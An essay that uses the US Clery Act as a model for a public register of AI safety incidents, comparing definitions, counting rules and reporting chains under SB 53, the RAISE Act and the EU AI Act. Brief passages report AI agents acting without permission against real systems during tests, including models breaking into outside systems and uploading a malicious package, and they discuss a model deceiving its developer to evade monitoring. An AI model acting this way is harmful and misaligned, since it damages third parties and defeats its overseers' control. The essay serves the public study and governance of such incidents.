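# The Clery Act as a Model for Publicly Reporting AI Safety Incidents

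## The Clery Act and AI incident reporting in outline

The Clery Act is a United States federal law that requires colleges and universities to count reported crimes on and near their campuses, publish the figures every year, and warn students and staff when a reported crime poses a continuing threat. It covers every domestic institution that takes part in the federal student aid programmes. Congress passed the law in 1990 and officially renamed it the Jeanne Clery Campus Safety Act in 2024. A college breaks the law if it leaves a reported robbery out of its figures, but not simply because the robbery happened.

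California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have recently passed laws requiring some AI developers to report serious incidents involving their systems to an authority. Those reports go to officials, whereas colleges publish their crime figures under their own names. Whether the Clery Act would be a good model for a public register of AI incidents depends on how well each of its parts has worked for colleges, and more than thirty years of results are available to examine.

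### From a murder at Lehigh to a federal law

On 5 April 1986, a fellow student raped and murdered Jeanne Clery, a 19-year-old in her first year at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, in her residence hall room. He got in because people had propped several doors open, according to Lehigh's campus safety pages. Her parents, Connie and Howard Clery, then discovered how hard it was for families to learn about campus safety, according to the Clery Center's memorial *Remembering Connie Clery*. They sued Lehigh, arguing that it had failed to provide security and had covered up campus crime, and settled for an undisclosed sum. SecurityInfoWatch, a trade news site, reported that they used the money to set up Security on Campus, a watchdog group now called the Clery Center.

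The Clerys pressed for a law that made colleges report crimes, so that families could make sound decisions about safety. This addressed concealment rather than poor security, for which they might have sought compulsory door alarms. Pennsylvania acted first with its College and University Security Act, which required crime statistics, descriptions of security policies and an open crime log. The Clery Center's policy history describes this act as the basis of the federal law.

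In the *Student Right-To-Know and Campus Security Act* (1990), the U.S. Congress first noted how poor the data on campus crime were. Of some 8,000 institutions in the student aid programmes, only 352 gave crime statistics directly to the Federal Bureau of Investigation. Others reported through local police or state agencies, and their campus figures could not be separated from the rest. Several states had passed or were considering reporting laws, but these had no common standard. The first version of the federal law required colleges to publish up to three years of figures for six offences (murder, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary and motor vehicle theft), along with arrests for alcohol, drug and weapons offences. Colleges also had to describe their security policies and tell the campus promptly about crimes that threatened others. They had to send the figures to the Department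 of Education only if it asked.

The law worked badly at first. The Student Press Law Center's *Student media guide to the Clery Act* (2010) blames confusion about the requirements and officials who kept trying to hide campus crime. The Department of Education drew mounting criticism for lax enforcement, and Congress responded in 1998 by amending the law and naming it after Jeanne Clery. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the Clery Act* (2014) records several other changes made by the amendments. Congress added arson and negligent manslaughter to the crimes colleges had to count, and extended the area covered to adjoining public property and certain buildings away from the main campus. It required any college with a police or security department to keep a public crime log. It also required every college to send its figures to the Department of Education each year, so that figures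 previously scattered across thousands of pamphlets were collected in one national data set.

The other amendments mostly added subjects that colleges must cover. In 1992 Congress required policies to protect the rights of sexual assault survivors, and in 2000 it added information on registered sex offenders. In 2008, the year after the shootings at Virginia Tech, it added emergency response procedures, fire safety reporting and further categories of hate crime. In 2013 it added domestic violence, dating violence and stalking. The latest amendment is the Stop Campus Hazing Act, *Public Law 118–173* (2024). Colleges must now count incidents of hazing, meaning dangerous or abusive treatment of people who are joining or belong to a student organisation. They must also publish a separate report, updated at least twice a year, that names each recognised student organisation they have found responsible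 for hazing.

After all this a college has five main reporting duties, which the Clery Center sets out in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*:

- If it has a police or security department, it must enter reported crimes in a daily log, normally within two business days, and let the public read it.
- By 1 October each year it must publish an annual security report with three calendar years of crime statistics.
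- It must issue a timely warning when a crime that comes to its attention poses a serious or continuing threat to the campus.
- It must send an emergency notification when there is an immediate danger to health or safety, whether or not a crime is involved; a disease outbreak or a storm can be enough.
- It must include policy statements in the annual report that explain, for example, how to report a crime, who can enter campus buildings and what powers the campus police have.

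The statistics cover only the campus, adjoining public property, and some other buildings that the college or its recognised student groups control. These places are known as Clery geography. The college must count a reported crime there if a campus security authority knows of it. These authorities are designated people and offices, and they include residence hall advisers and athletics coaches.

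### Disclosure as a form of regulation

The Clery Center calls the Act a consumer protection law, and the text of the 1990 statute supports this. Its first half required colleges to publish their graduation rates to help prospective students judge what a college had to offer. Its second half applied the same idea to crime. Congress found that applicants and their parents should have access to a college's crime statistics and security policies.

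The reasoning behind such a law is that a college knows more about crime on its campus than applicants can find out. If the college has to publish its crime figures, applicants can weigh safety along with cost and reputation, and choose another college. Students who have already enrolled can take precautions, and parents, reporters and trustees can ask why the burglary figure has doubled. A college that expects those reactions has a reason to fix its locks without being ordered to, and the state doesn't have to decide how many guards each campus needs. That is probably an advantage, because a rural seminary and a large city university have little in common.

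In 1990, Congress specified that the new reporting rules did not authorize the Secretary of Education to require particular security policies or practices. Colleges had to report truthfully, and to receive student aid money they had to certify that they had a security policy and had met the disclosure rules. The Department of Education can enforce that commitment by fining a college that breaks the rules or restricting its access to federal student aid, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Clery Act and Postsecondary Institutions* (2024).

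This approach works only if readers see the figures, understand them and can act on them. Understanding them may be the hardest part. The Clery Center warns that a higher count often means that a college has made it easy to report a crime, so an applicant who picks the college with the lowest count could be picking the one where crimes are hardest to report. The approach also relies on the honesty of the institutions it is supposed to discipline, because each college compiles its own count.

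The Act is also no longer purely a disclosure law. Colleges must now run prompt and fair disciplinary proceedings in cases of sexual assault, domestic violence, dating violence and stalking, give victims a written explanation of their rights, and offer prevention programmes to students and employees. A college could publish perfect statistics and still fail in these duties. Any improvement in campus safety credited to the Act could therefore be due to the published figures or to these later duties. This has some bearing on AI, since a public register would copy only the publication of figures.

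### AI incidents and the laws on reporting them

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm; some definitions also include events that nearly did. Several incidents from 2026 happened during safety testing. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software themselves) acting without permission against real systems and people. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. Between July and September, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.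 More everyday harms, such as fraud committed with a cloned voice, also count as incidents.

Nobody has a full count of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, recorded 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and Schwab and colleagues treat such numbers as evidence of a rising trend but not as a complete picture. Campus crime data were similarly incomplete in 1990, when a few hundred colleges volunteered figures and the public had to guess at the rest.

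The new AI laws address the gap by placing duties on companies. The American laws cover frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. New York's RAISE Act puts its reporting duty on large developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to a November 2026 report by The Paypers, a payments news site. The European Union's AI Act also covers companies other than frontier developers. Article 73 applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, in fields such as hiring or medical devices, while Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models.

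| Law | Who must report | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 2 August 2026 in the Act as passed |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 |

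The reporting duty in Article 73 probably keeps its original start date of 2 August 2026 formally, but will have its practical effect later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, but did not list Article 73 among the delayed provisions. The amending law that followed, the 2026 Digital Omnibus on AI, moved one class of providers to reporting directly to the European AI Office and kept the same deadlines for them. Schwab and colleagues class Article 73 as binding and in force, but their data stop at 30 July 2026, three days before the original start date, so "in force" can hardly mean that companies were already filing reports. A duty on providers of high-risk systems also has little to apply to while the rules that make a system high-risk are on hold.

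Such duties are rare elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, official guidance, strategies and pending bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU. They excluded the United States and China because they wanted places that host no frontier developer. They recorded an absence only after completing a predefined search and showing the result to an outside expert. Ten of the twenty have no duty of their own to report serious incidents involving general-purpose AI. Two of these, France and Germany, are covered by EU law. The other eight have no such duty from any source: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample has a binding duty in force that requires AI model providers to report serious incidents.

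The survey's strict test makes the gap look somewhat wider than it is. The test counted a duty only if the trigger was grave, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure. The instrument also had to address general-purpose AI specifically, so a general rule on reporting faulty medical devices would not qualify just because one of the devices contained AI. Still, the duties that passed were often incomplete. A workable duty, on this account, names a body to receive the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. Of the 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, 19 attach no consequence, and only three combine a consequence with a deadline.

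The largest difference from the Clery Act is that none of those four elements requires publication. A company could satisfy all four with a confidential report. The sample also contains no body responsible for collecting different companies' reports so that they can be compared. American colleges have had to send their figures to a single federal department since the 1998 amendments, and anyone can now compare colleges on its website.

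*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, makes nearly the same case for publishing as the Clerys did. It argues that transparency can help consumers and the public make better-informed decisions. It treats adverse event reporting as a separate principle, mainly as a way to help governments monitor harms after release and update existing regulation. Its historical lessons come from the internet, consumer products and energy policy. No published proposal appears to develop the comparison between the Clery Act and AI incident reporting.

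The comparison divides the Act into six parts. A definition settles which events count, and a method of collection passes reports from hall advisers or software engineers to the person who keeps the count. Publication gives the count to people who can use it, and warnings cover dangers that cannot wait for the annual report in October. Penalties have to leave an institution worse off for underreporting than for publishing a bad figure honestly. The last part is checking, which depends on who holds the records. An inspector who doubts a college's burglary count can ask the town police for theirs, but most records of what an AI model did belong to the company that runs it.

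## What counts as an incident, and how many times it is counted

A college adds a crime to its statistics when the alleged offence is on a fixed list, took place inside Clery geography, and was reported to a campus security authority or the local police. Each condition has its own rules, which leave the college little discretion.

### What a college has to count

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Institutional security policies and crime statistics* (2019), which implements the Act, lists the offences that colleges must count. The main group consists of the offences that Congress listed in 1990 and 1998, from murder to arson, and three sex offences besides rape. Dating violence, domestic violence and stalking form a separate group. For alcohol, drugs and weapons, colleges count disciplinary referrals as well as arrests. Theft, simple assault, intimidation and vandalism count only when they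 are hate crimes, as when a thief chooses a victim because of her religion.

Clery geography has three parts. The campus is the land and buildings that a college owns or controls in one reasonably contiguous area and uses for its educational purposes. It includes a shop on college land run by an outside company, if students often use it. Noncampus property means the houses of recognised student organisations, plus more distant buildings that the college controls and its students often use for their education. Public property means the streets, pavements and car parks within the campus or right beside it. *The Handbook for Campus Safety and Security Reporting*, the Department of Education's manual for college staff, gives the example of a student who shoots another dead in a popular bar off campus. The college does not count the killing, because it happened on private premises outside these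 three areas.

The boundaries are loosely defined. The Department of Education has since replaced the Handbook with the much shorter *Clery Act Appendix for FSA Handbook*, which sets no distance for "reasonably contiguous" and lets each college determine which student organisations it officially recognises. The Department accepts any reasonable reading of the terms as long as the college explains them to readers. It chose this approach because, in its view, colleges worried about findings of under-reporting had drawn their maps too wide and given readers too many statistics.

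Colleges count all alleged offences, not only those that end in a finding of guilt, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *The Clery Act, as Amended by the Stop Campus Hazing Act* (2025). A report still counts if the accused is acquitted or the prosecutor drops the case. The college may remove a report only if sworn police officers have fully investigated it and formally found it false or baseless. It can't remove one because the victim refuses to help the prosecution or because the stolen goods turned up. It must also publish how many reports it removed, which is a useful check because many colleges employ their own sworn officers, who can make that finding.

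Colleges count a crime in the year it is reported. If a student tells the dean in 2025 about a rape in 2023, the college includes it in the 2025 figure, so a sudden rise may be partly due to crimes from earlier years.

### How one event becomes several crimes, or one

Colleges take most of their definitions from the manuals of the FBI's Uniform Crime Reporting programme, through which American police forces voluntarily report crime figures. They take their definitions of domestic violence, dating violence and stalking from the Violence Against Women Act.

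The unit of counting depends on the offence. Colleges count homicides, sex offences and aggravated assaults by victim, and vehicle thefts by vehicle. They count robberies, burglaries and arsons by operation, meaning each separate criminal act counts once, however many people it affects. *Counting Crimes*, a set of Clery training slides, gives the same units.

When one event involves several offences, the Hierarchy Rule normally requires the college to count only the most serious. If someone rapes and robs a student, the college counts the rape but not the robbery. But arson always counts, and a sex offence counts even when the same event includes a murder. The rule doesn't apply in the separate tables for hate crimes and relationship violence.

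| Event | What the college counts |
|---|---|
| A thief enters five student rooms in one night and takes a wallet from one | 5 burglaries |
| A thief enters five offices in one academic building in one night | 1 burglary |
| A robber stabs three students and takes their phones | 1 robbery |
| An attacker stabs three students and takes nothing | 3 aggravated assaults |
| An arsonist burns a residence hall, killing 12 people and putting 6 in hospital | 1 arson, 12 murders, 6 aggravated assaults |

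The burglaries and the fire follow the Handbook's own examples and rules, while the stabbings apply its rules to an invented case. Some of the reasoning is sensible. Each student's room is a separate dwelling because she lives there, whereas one organisation controls all the offices. But the rules can also produce odd results. The three stabbed students suffer the same wounds in both cases, yet the college reports fewer crimes if the attacker also steals from them.

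### Categories that drifted away from their source

The Clery Act borrowed from the FBI's rules so that readers could compare a campus with the city around it, but by 2015 college leaders were complaining that readers couldn't make that comparison. *Recalibrating Regulation of Colleges and Universities* (Task Force on Federal Regulation of Higher Education, 2015) reports that task force staff asked campus police officers how to classify the theft of a laptop by someone who comes into a room. The officers all immediately said it was larceny, or ordinary theft, under the FBI's rules, but they argued over whether it was burglary or larceny under Clery and never agreed. The classification determines whether the theft appears in Clery statistics at all, because Clery counts larceny only when it is a hate crime.

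The laptop question didn't say whether there was trespass, which is what separates burglary from larceny in the Handbook's examples. A guest who pockets a ring while her host is in the bathroom commits larceny, while a stranger who walks through an unlocked door and takes a wallet commits burglary. But the missing fact doesn't explain why the same officers had no trouble with the FBI version. The task force blamed pages of examples that differ between the two manuals.

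It also cited an analysis in which a single incident could be counted as 31 Clery crimes. Much smaller incidents can also be counted more than once. If a student reports that her former boyfriend raped her in her residence hall room, the college counts a rape and an incident of dating violence in its on-campus figures, then counts both again in its student housing figures. This matters little to someone reading one table at a time, but adding the tables together would give four crimes for one attack.

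The gap between the Clery and FBI definitions has since widened. Most Clery definitions come from the manual of the FBI's Summary Reporting System, which the FBI had planned to retire in January 2021. In June 2025 the FBI replaced its offence of fondling with a broader one, "criminal sexual contact", which covers touching any part of the body and touching meant to humiliate. The Clery definitions are in an appendix to the regulations and will not change until the Department goes through formal rulemaking, according to *OCR Will Use the Broader NIBRS "Criminal Sexual Contact" Definition* (Carter, 2026). The Department's civil rights office already applies the new definition in sex discrimination cases, so an act can count as sexual assault in those cases but not under Clery. Clery rules are on the Department's 2026 agenda, according to *Higher Ed Rules to Watch* (Mitropoulos and Richard, 2026).

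Freezing a definition keeps a college's 2026 figure comparable with its 2024 figure, but the definition gradually stops matching the one the police use.

### What the AI definitions cover

"AI incident" is a much newer term than "burglary". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, still called it an "emerging term" in 2024. The OECD defines it as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. The EU's AI Act uses the narrower term "serious incident", and Article 73 requires these incidents to be reported. Both definitions include harm caused indirectly and sort harm into four kinds.

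| Kind of harm | OECD: AI incident | EU AI Act: serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| People | Injury or other harm to health | Death or serious harm to health |
| Critical infrastructure | Disruption of its management and operation | Disruption of its management or operation that is both serious and irreversible |
| Rights | Human rights violations, or breaches of law protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights | Breaches of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights |
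| Property and surroundings | Harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) makes the European terms more precise. Serious harm to health includes any condition that puts someone in hospital. An incident causes harm indirectly if, for instance, a system misreads a medical scan and a doctor who relies on that reading gives the wrong treatment. A breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it is significant and on a large scale. The guidance was still a draft when Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, listed it in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. According to the bank, the reporting duty starts only when the delayed rules for high-risk systems do.

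California took a different route. SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm.
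- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The final version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version set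 a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Only the deception clause covers events that have hurt nobody. The theft of a frontier model's weights would not trigger the first clause if nobody had yet been injured, and the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also fell outside the law. The EU and OECD definitions also require actual harm, though the OECD classifies potentially harmful events separately as AI hazards. The AI Incident Database is broader and accepts both alleged harms and near harms.

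The Clery Act is closer to the database on this point than to the AI laws, because colleges count attempts. If a passer-by frightens off a man who is trying to rape a student on the pavement beside the campus, the college reports a rape. If a burglar searches a room and leaves with nothing, the college still reports a burglary. By that standard, if an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the incident would count even if someone stopped the agent before it did any damage. The EU and California laws would probably not require a report.

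The laws also differ in who judges a report. A college can't dismiss an allegation because it finds the evidence weak, and it needs a sworn officer's finding before it can strike out a report. Under Article 73, the AI system must have caused the harm or be likely to have caused it, and the provider investigates. Developers explain on SB 53's reporting form why an incident qualifies, so they have to reach a view before they file. Neither of these laws has an equivalent of the sworn officer. A register that counted every user's complaint about a chatbot would be useless, so companies need to filter reports. But they could publish how many credible reports they had rejected, just as colleges publish the number of unfounded reports.

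### One faulty update, 40 businesses, 3,000 people

Suppose a developer releases a faulty update to a model it hosts. Forty businesses have built the model into recruitment software that they sell to employers. The update causes the software to reject 3,000 qualified applicants from one ethnic group before the developer reverses the change.

Counting by fault gives one incident, counting by product gives 40, and counting by victim gives 3,000. The Clery rules contain a precedent for each method: one arson, five burglaries for five student rooms, and a separate assault for every person wounded. The OECD's definition allows a "series of events" to be one incident, so it doesn't settle which method to use. Sidhu and colleagues list the problem as unsolved, both for harm spread across many people or deployments and for a recurring failure.

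The choice affects more than the total, since it can determine whether anyone has to report. On average each business has 75 victims. A business that looks only at its own customers might decide that 75 rejections is not the large-scale interference the Commission has in mind, and the other 39 might decide the same. Taken together, 3,000 rejections are much harder to dismiss. California's threshold of 50 casualties has a similar weakness. It applies to a single incident, so a developer that treated each victim as a separate incident would never reach it. (The recruitment failure falls outside SB 53 on any count, because nobody suffers bodily injury and the model does none of the things on the catastrophic list.)

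A workable rule would be to count each fault or act that a single correction would have stopped as one incident, and to publish the number of organisations affected and people harmed beside it. For example, if one update caused 40 businesses to reject 3,000 people, reversing it would have prevented all the rejections, so the entry would list 1 incident, 40 businesses and 3,000 people. Colleges already do much the same for fatal arson, reporting the arson and the deaths as separate figures.

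The extra columns are needed because the number of incidents alone can rank companies in the wrong order. If a second developer had 12 unrelated minor faults that each harmed one person, it would report 12 times as many incidents as the first, even though the first had harmed 250 times as many people.

Companies would try to stretch the rule, for example by blaming three years of different failures on "training data" and reporting a single incident. The rule should therefore require a developer to name the correction it made, and a failure that returns after the developer has declared it fixed should count as new. Colleges count a course of stalking again in each year in which someone reports it. An AI company could likewise list a fault again when it continues into a new year, with that year's victims. Misuse could follow the robbery rule. If a gang used a model to defraud 500 people in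 one scheme, the scheme would count as one incident with 500 victims.

The number of victims would still be hard to find. The developer may know that 40 businesses received the update but not which applicants their software rejected, and some of those applicants would have been rejected anyway. An accurate entry would therefore often have to give a range.

### What could replace geography

Clery geography, the set of places where a school must count reported crimes, depends mainly on what the school controls. An AI model has no campus, but the company's control over it varies with where it runs.

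| Where the model is running | Nearest Clery equivalent | Who would report |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own systems, including tests and internal work | A campus building | The developer |
| The developer's hosted service, used directly by the public | A campus building open to visitors | The developer |
| A deployer's product | A shop on college land run by another company | The deployer, and the developer if the model was at fault |
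| A copy of openly released weights | A fraternity house the college doesn't recognise | Whoever runs the copy, and the developer for faults present at release |

The harm may occur outside the company where the failure began, as it did when Anthropic's models broke into other people's systems during the company's cybersecurity tests. The Handbook has a rule for such cases under arson. A college counts a fire that starts on campus and spreads to the house next door, but not one that starts in the house and spreads to campus. The equivalent for AI is to assign an incident to the place where the failure began, which would put those break-ins in Anthropic's count.

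SB 53 already covers the developer's own systems. A frontier developer must report any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", and the reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. The law puts no such duty on a deployer that isn't itself a frontier developer. In the EU, Article 73 applies to the provider of the high-risk system, normally the company that sells it under its own name. In the recruitment example, that means the 40 businesses rather than the developer of the underlying model. Each would report to the authority in the country where the incident occurred or, if it didn't know the country, where the employer using the software has its business. The law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the developer has a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European AI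 Office if its model is a general-purpose one with systemic risk. One bad update could therefore produce at least 41 reports to several authorities.

The reporting chain is shorter when one company makes both the model and the product. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says such systems come under the AI Office. *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, by the Portuguese law firm Abreu Advogados, says their providers report serious incidents directly to the Office.

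It is better for both the deployer and the developer to report an incident in a deployer's product, provided that the register combines their reports into one entry. The deployer is likely to hear first from the people harmed. The developer can see that 40 deployers have the same problem, which no single deployer can see. If every report named the model and its version, the register could group the 40 deployers' reports as one incident, attribute it to the developer, and list the businesses affected.

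Some incidents will be hard to trace to either the model or the deployer, such as when the model gives a poor answer and the deployer's instructions make it worse. Under the Clery Act's arson rule, a college must count a deliberate fire even if investigators can't tell whether it began on campus or next door. It seems reasonable to have developers of hosted models count such incidents, because they have the best means of finding the cause and would gain by looking. This would also tempt deployers to blame the model for their own mistakes, so the register should mark these entries as unresolved.

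Openly released weights are the hardest case. Anyone can download a copy, modify it and run it on private machines, and the developer then has no usage records and cannot recall the model. A test based on control would leave out incidents involving these copies. The task force had similarly complained that colleges count crimes in recognised fraternity houses but not those in unrecognised ones, which families may well want to know about. Leaving out open models would also give companies a reason to release models instead of hosting them, since doing so could lower their counts.

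A separate table for open models, listed by model name, would avoid this without making the developer responsible for every misuse by strangers. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards and uses it for fraud is responsible for that fraud, but the developer is at fault if the released weights give dangerous instructions to ordinary users, wherever the model runs. Many of these reports would have to come from outsiders. California already lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the same state office that developers report to, though the office does not have to review the public's reports.

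### Whether any AI category is as settled as burglary

Burglary requires a trespass, a structure, and intent to commit a theft or another felony inside. A structure has four walls, a roof and a door, so a gym locker or a tent doesn't qualify. Officials still disagree about how to classify laptop thefts, but the disagreement is over one missing fact in borderline cases. A clerk with the police report can classify most cases in a minute.

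No AI category is that settled. SB 53 uses "loss of control" without defining it. Its deception clause requires a developer to decide whether its model was deceiving it and, if so, whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Two careful companies could reach different answers from the same logs.

Researchers have built several schemes for sorting incidents, which Sidhu and colleagues divide into those based on causes and those based on harms. One scheme, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes, but nobody has applied any of them to the whole collection. Sidhu and colleagues think this variety may be useful because different schemes suit different questions. That is fair for research, but a table comparing companies needs one compulsory scheme. It should probably be based on harms, because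 schemes based on technology can become outdated. The same paper notes that one designed before transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

The most clearly defined categories of AI incident are borrowed from other fields. A death can be identified even if its cause is disputed, and the Commission took its list of serious health harms largely from guidance on medical devices. Unauthorised entry into a computer system is another good candidate because it resembles trespass, doesn't depend on the model's intent, and can usually be established from company records before anyone is harmed. Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 makes it a separate category.

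A register could at first count only deaths, injuries needing hospital treatment, and unauthorised entry, and describe everything else in words until the terms have settled. Someone would also need to keep the definitions current. California's Department of Technology must review the legal definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer" every year, but the law does not require it to review "critical safety incident". New York now uses the same definition of that term in a separate statute, and if either legislature amends its text alone, the two states' figures will begin to diverge, as the FBI's and the colleges' did.

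## How incidents reach the people who count them

Suppose a man rapes a student in her residence hall room. The offence is on the Clery list and the room is on campus, so the college must count it if a campus security authority or the local police hear of it. Whether it appears in the table the following October depends mostly on whom she tells.

### From the victim to the published table

The Code of Federal Regulations recognises four groups of campus security authority:

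- the campus police or security department
- other people with security duties, such as someone who checks who enters a building
- any person or office that the college's own policy names as a place to report crimes
- officials with significant responsibility for student and campus activities, such as housing or discipline

The last group normally includes deans, coaches, hall advisers and the Title IX coordinators who handle complaints under the 1972 federal law against sex discrimination in education. According to the Clery Center, the Department of Education has typically not included cafeteria staff, clerical staff or lecturers who only teach.

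Campus security authorities pass on any allegation they believe was made in good faith, without investigating it. Their report can leave out the victim's name. The campus police or a compliance officer then checks whether the offence and its location meet the rules for counting. If a student tells a hall adviser about a rape and the adviser forgets to pass it on, the student has still reported it, so the college's figure is too low. The law doesn't require colleges to train these authorities, so an adviser may not know she has to pass reports on.

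Pastoral and professional counsellors are exempt from reporting while they act as counsellors, so a student can get help without triggering a report. A college must give victims a way to report incidents confidentially for inclusion in the statistics, and it may encourage counsellors to tell the people they see about this option.

| Whom the student tells | Does the college have to count the rape? |
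|---|---|
| A friend | Only if the friend or someone else tells an authority or the police |
| A counsellor or chaplain, in that role | No |
| A lecturer with no other duties | Usually not |
| A hall adviser, coach or Title IX coordinator | Yes |
| The college's anonymous online form | Yes |
| The town police | Yes, but the college may never hear of it |

Most victims don't report in a way that gets the incident into the published statistics. *Report on the 2024 Higher Education Sexual Misconduct and Awareness Survey* (Cantor, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) draws on 42,133 completed responses from students at ten universities, a response rate of 23.4%. Of the women who had experienced sexual contact by force or while unable to consent, 30% had contacted a support programme or reporting office, compared with 15.4% of the men. The women who hadn't contacted one most often explained that they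 could handle it themselves (52.3%) or that it wasn't serious enough (47.2%).

Even the victims who sought help mostly went to counsellors, whose knowledge of an incident doesn't add it to the college's count. Among victims of any kind of sexual misconduct who contacted a programme, 54.8% went to counselling, 14.9% to campus police and 7.1% to local police. If the assaulted women followed the same pattern, only four or five in every hundred of them went to campus police. Some of the others will have told a Title IX office or another authority, so colleges should count a larger share than that.

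Institutions can count confidential reports without exposing anyone. *Modernizing Campus Accountability* (Putrim, 2026) describes an Illinois law under which colleges publish the number of incidents reported confidentially or anonymously, as well as the number reported to Title IX coordinators and other responsible staff. A national register of AI incidents could likewise publish the number of confidential reports from users who want help but don't want anyone to read their conversations.

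### When the police do not answer

Our student might go straight to the town police. Each year the college must make a "reasonable, good-faith effort" to get figures from local police for crimes inside its Clery geography. It may rely on the figures they send, and if they send none, it isn't responsible for the missing figures.

This is fair to the college, which can't order a police force to search its files. But the regulation doesn't require the college to mark a figure as incomplete, so when a college lists zero robberies, a reader may be unable to tell whether there were none or the police didn't reply. Security Magazine reported that most universities in a study of audited colleges listed no off-campus sexual assaults in any given year. Clery leaves out private flats and bars, so some of those zeros may be accurate, but it would be surprising if they all were.

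### What the Title IX offices knew

Comparing a university's Clery figures with another count it holds can show how many incidents the published figures miss. In *The Clery Act's transparency purpose & campus sexual misconduct*, Rochford, Peek-Asa and colleagues (2025) compared the rates of sexual misconduct in Clery figures and Title IX office reports at 40 large research universities from 2014 to 2020. They found a "considerable undercount" in the Clery data, and the gap was similar whether or not a university published its Title IX figures. They concluded that Clery data are unsuitable for evaluating campus sexual misconduct.

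The Title IX counts were hard to get. A companion paper, *The impact of Title IX iterations on campus sexual misconduct reports* (Rochford, Peek-Asa and colleagues, 2025), describes how the team approached 64 universities, 29 of which already published figures for at least some years. Of the other 35, 14 declined because they were private and exempt from freedom of information law, and 10 replied that they kept no such records. That left 40 universities, and the team had to estimate 18.2% of the yearly figures.

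Clery totals can be lower than Title IX totals without any dishonesty, because Title IX offices also hear about harassment and about assaults in private flats, which Clery doesn't count. But Title IX coordinators are normally campus security authorities, so a rape in a residence hall that is reported to one of them belongs in both sets of figures. Comparing totals can't show how much of the gap comes from Clery's narrower rules and how much from reports that someone failed to pass on. That would require matching individual cases.

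College staff seem to know that their figures are incomplete. *A case series measuring campus and clinic level factors during implementation* asked staff at 28 campuses to look at their latest Clery report. Staff at only eight thought it accurately represented how common sexual violence was on their campus.

### From a faulty model to the company's records

In the recruitment example, a faulty update caused 40 businesses' software to reject 3,000 qualified applicants from one ethnic group. The developer's first chance to notice is through automated monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues describe the usual layers as fast classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs, slower ones that re-examine anything flagged, and periodic reviews of stored logs. Staff then sort real incidents from false alarms. These monitors would probably miss the recruitment failure, because each rejection is a normal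 answer to a permitted request. The pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of applications by ethnicity, and the developer may have no record of applicants' ethnicity.

The best evidence on how much monitors miss comes from Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of incidents there between June 2020 and February 2024. People, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other cloud services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other kinds of software. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors detected in the AI services, compared with 3.8% in the other services.

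These were mostly ordinary service faults. Among the severe cases the researchers read closely, about half involved slow or failing services and another 35.7% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, such as nonsensical answers or a broken content filter, and users often reported those. A monitor can time a slow response much more easily than it can recognise an unfair rejection, so the share of harmful incidents found by people rather than monitors is probably well above 38.3%. The data end in early 2024, and monitoring may have improved since.

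Because of Microsoft's policy, the paper also omits the number of incidents and gives percentages and normalised figures instead. A public register would need the actual counts.

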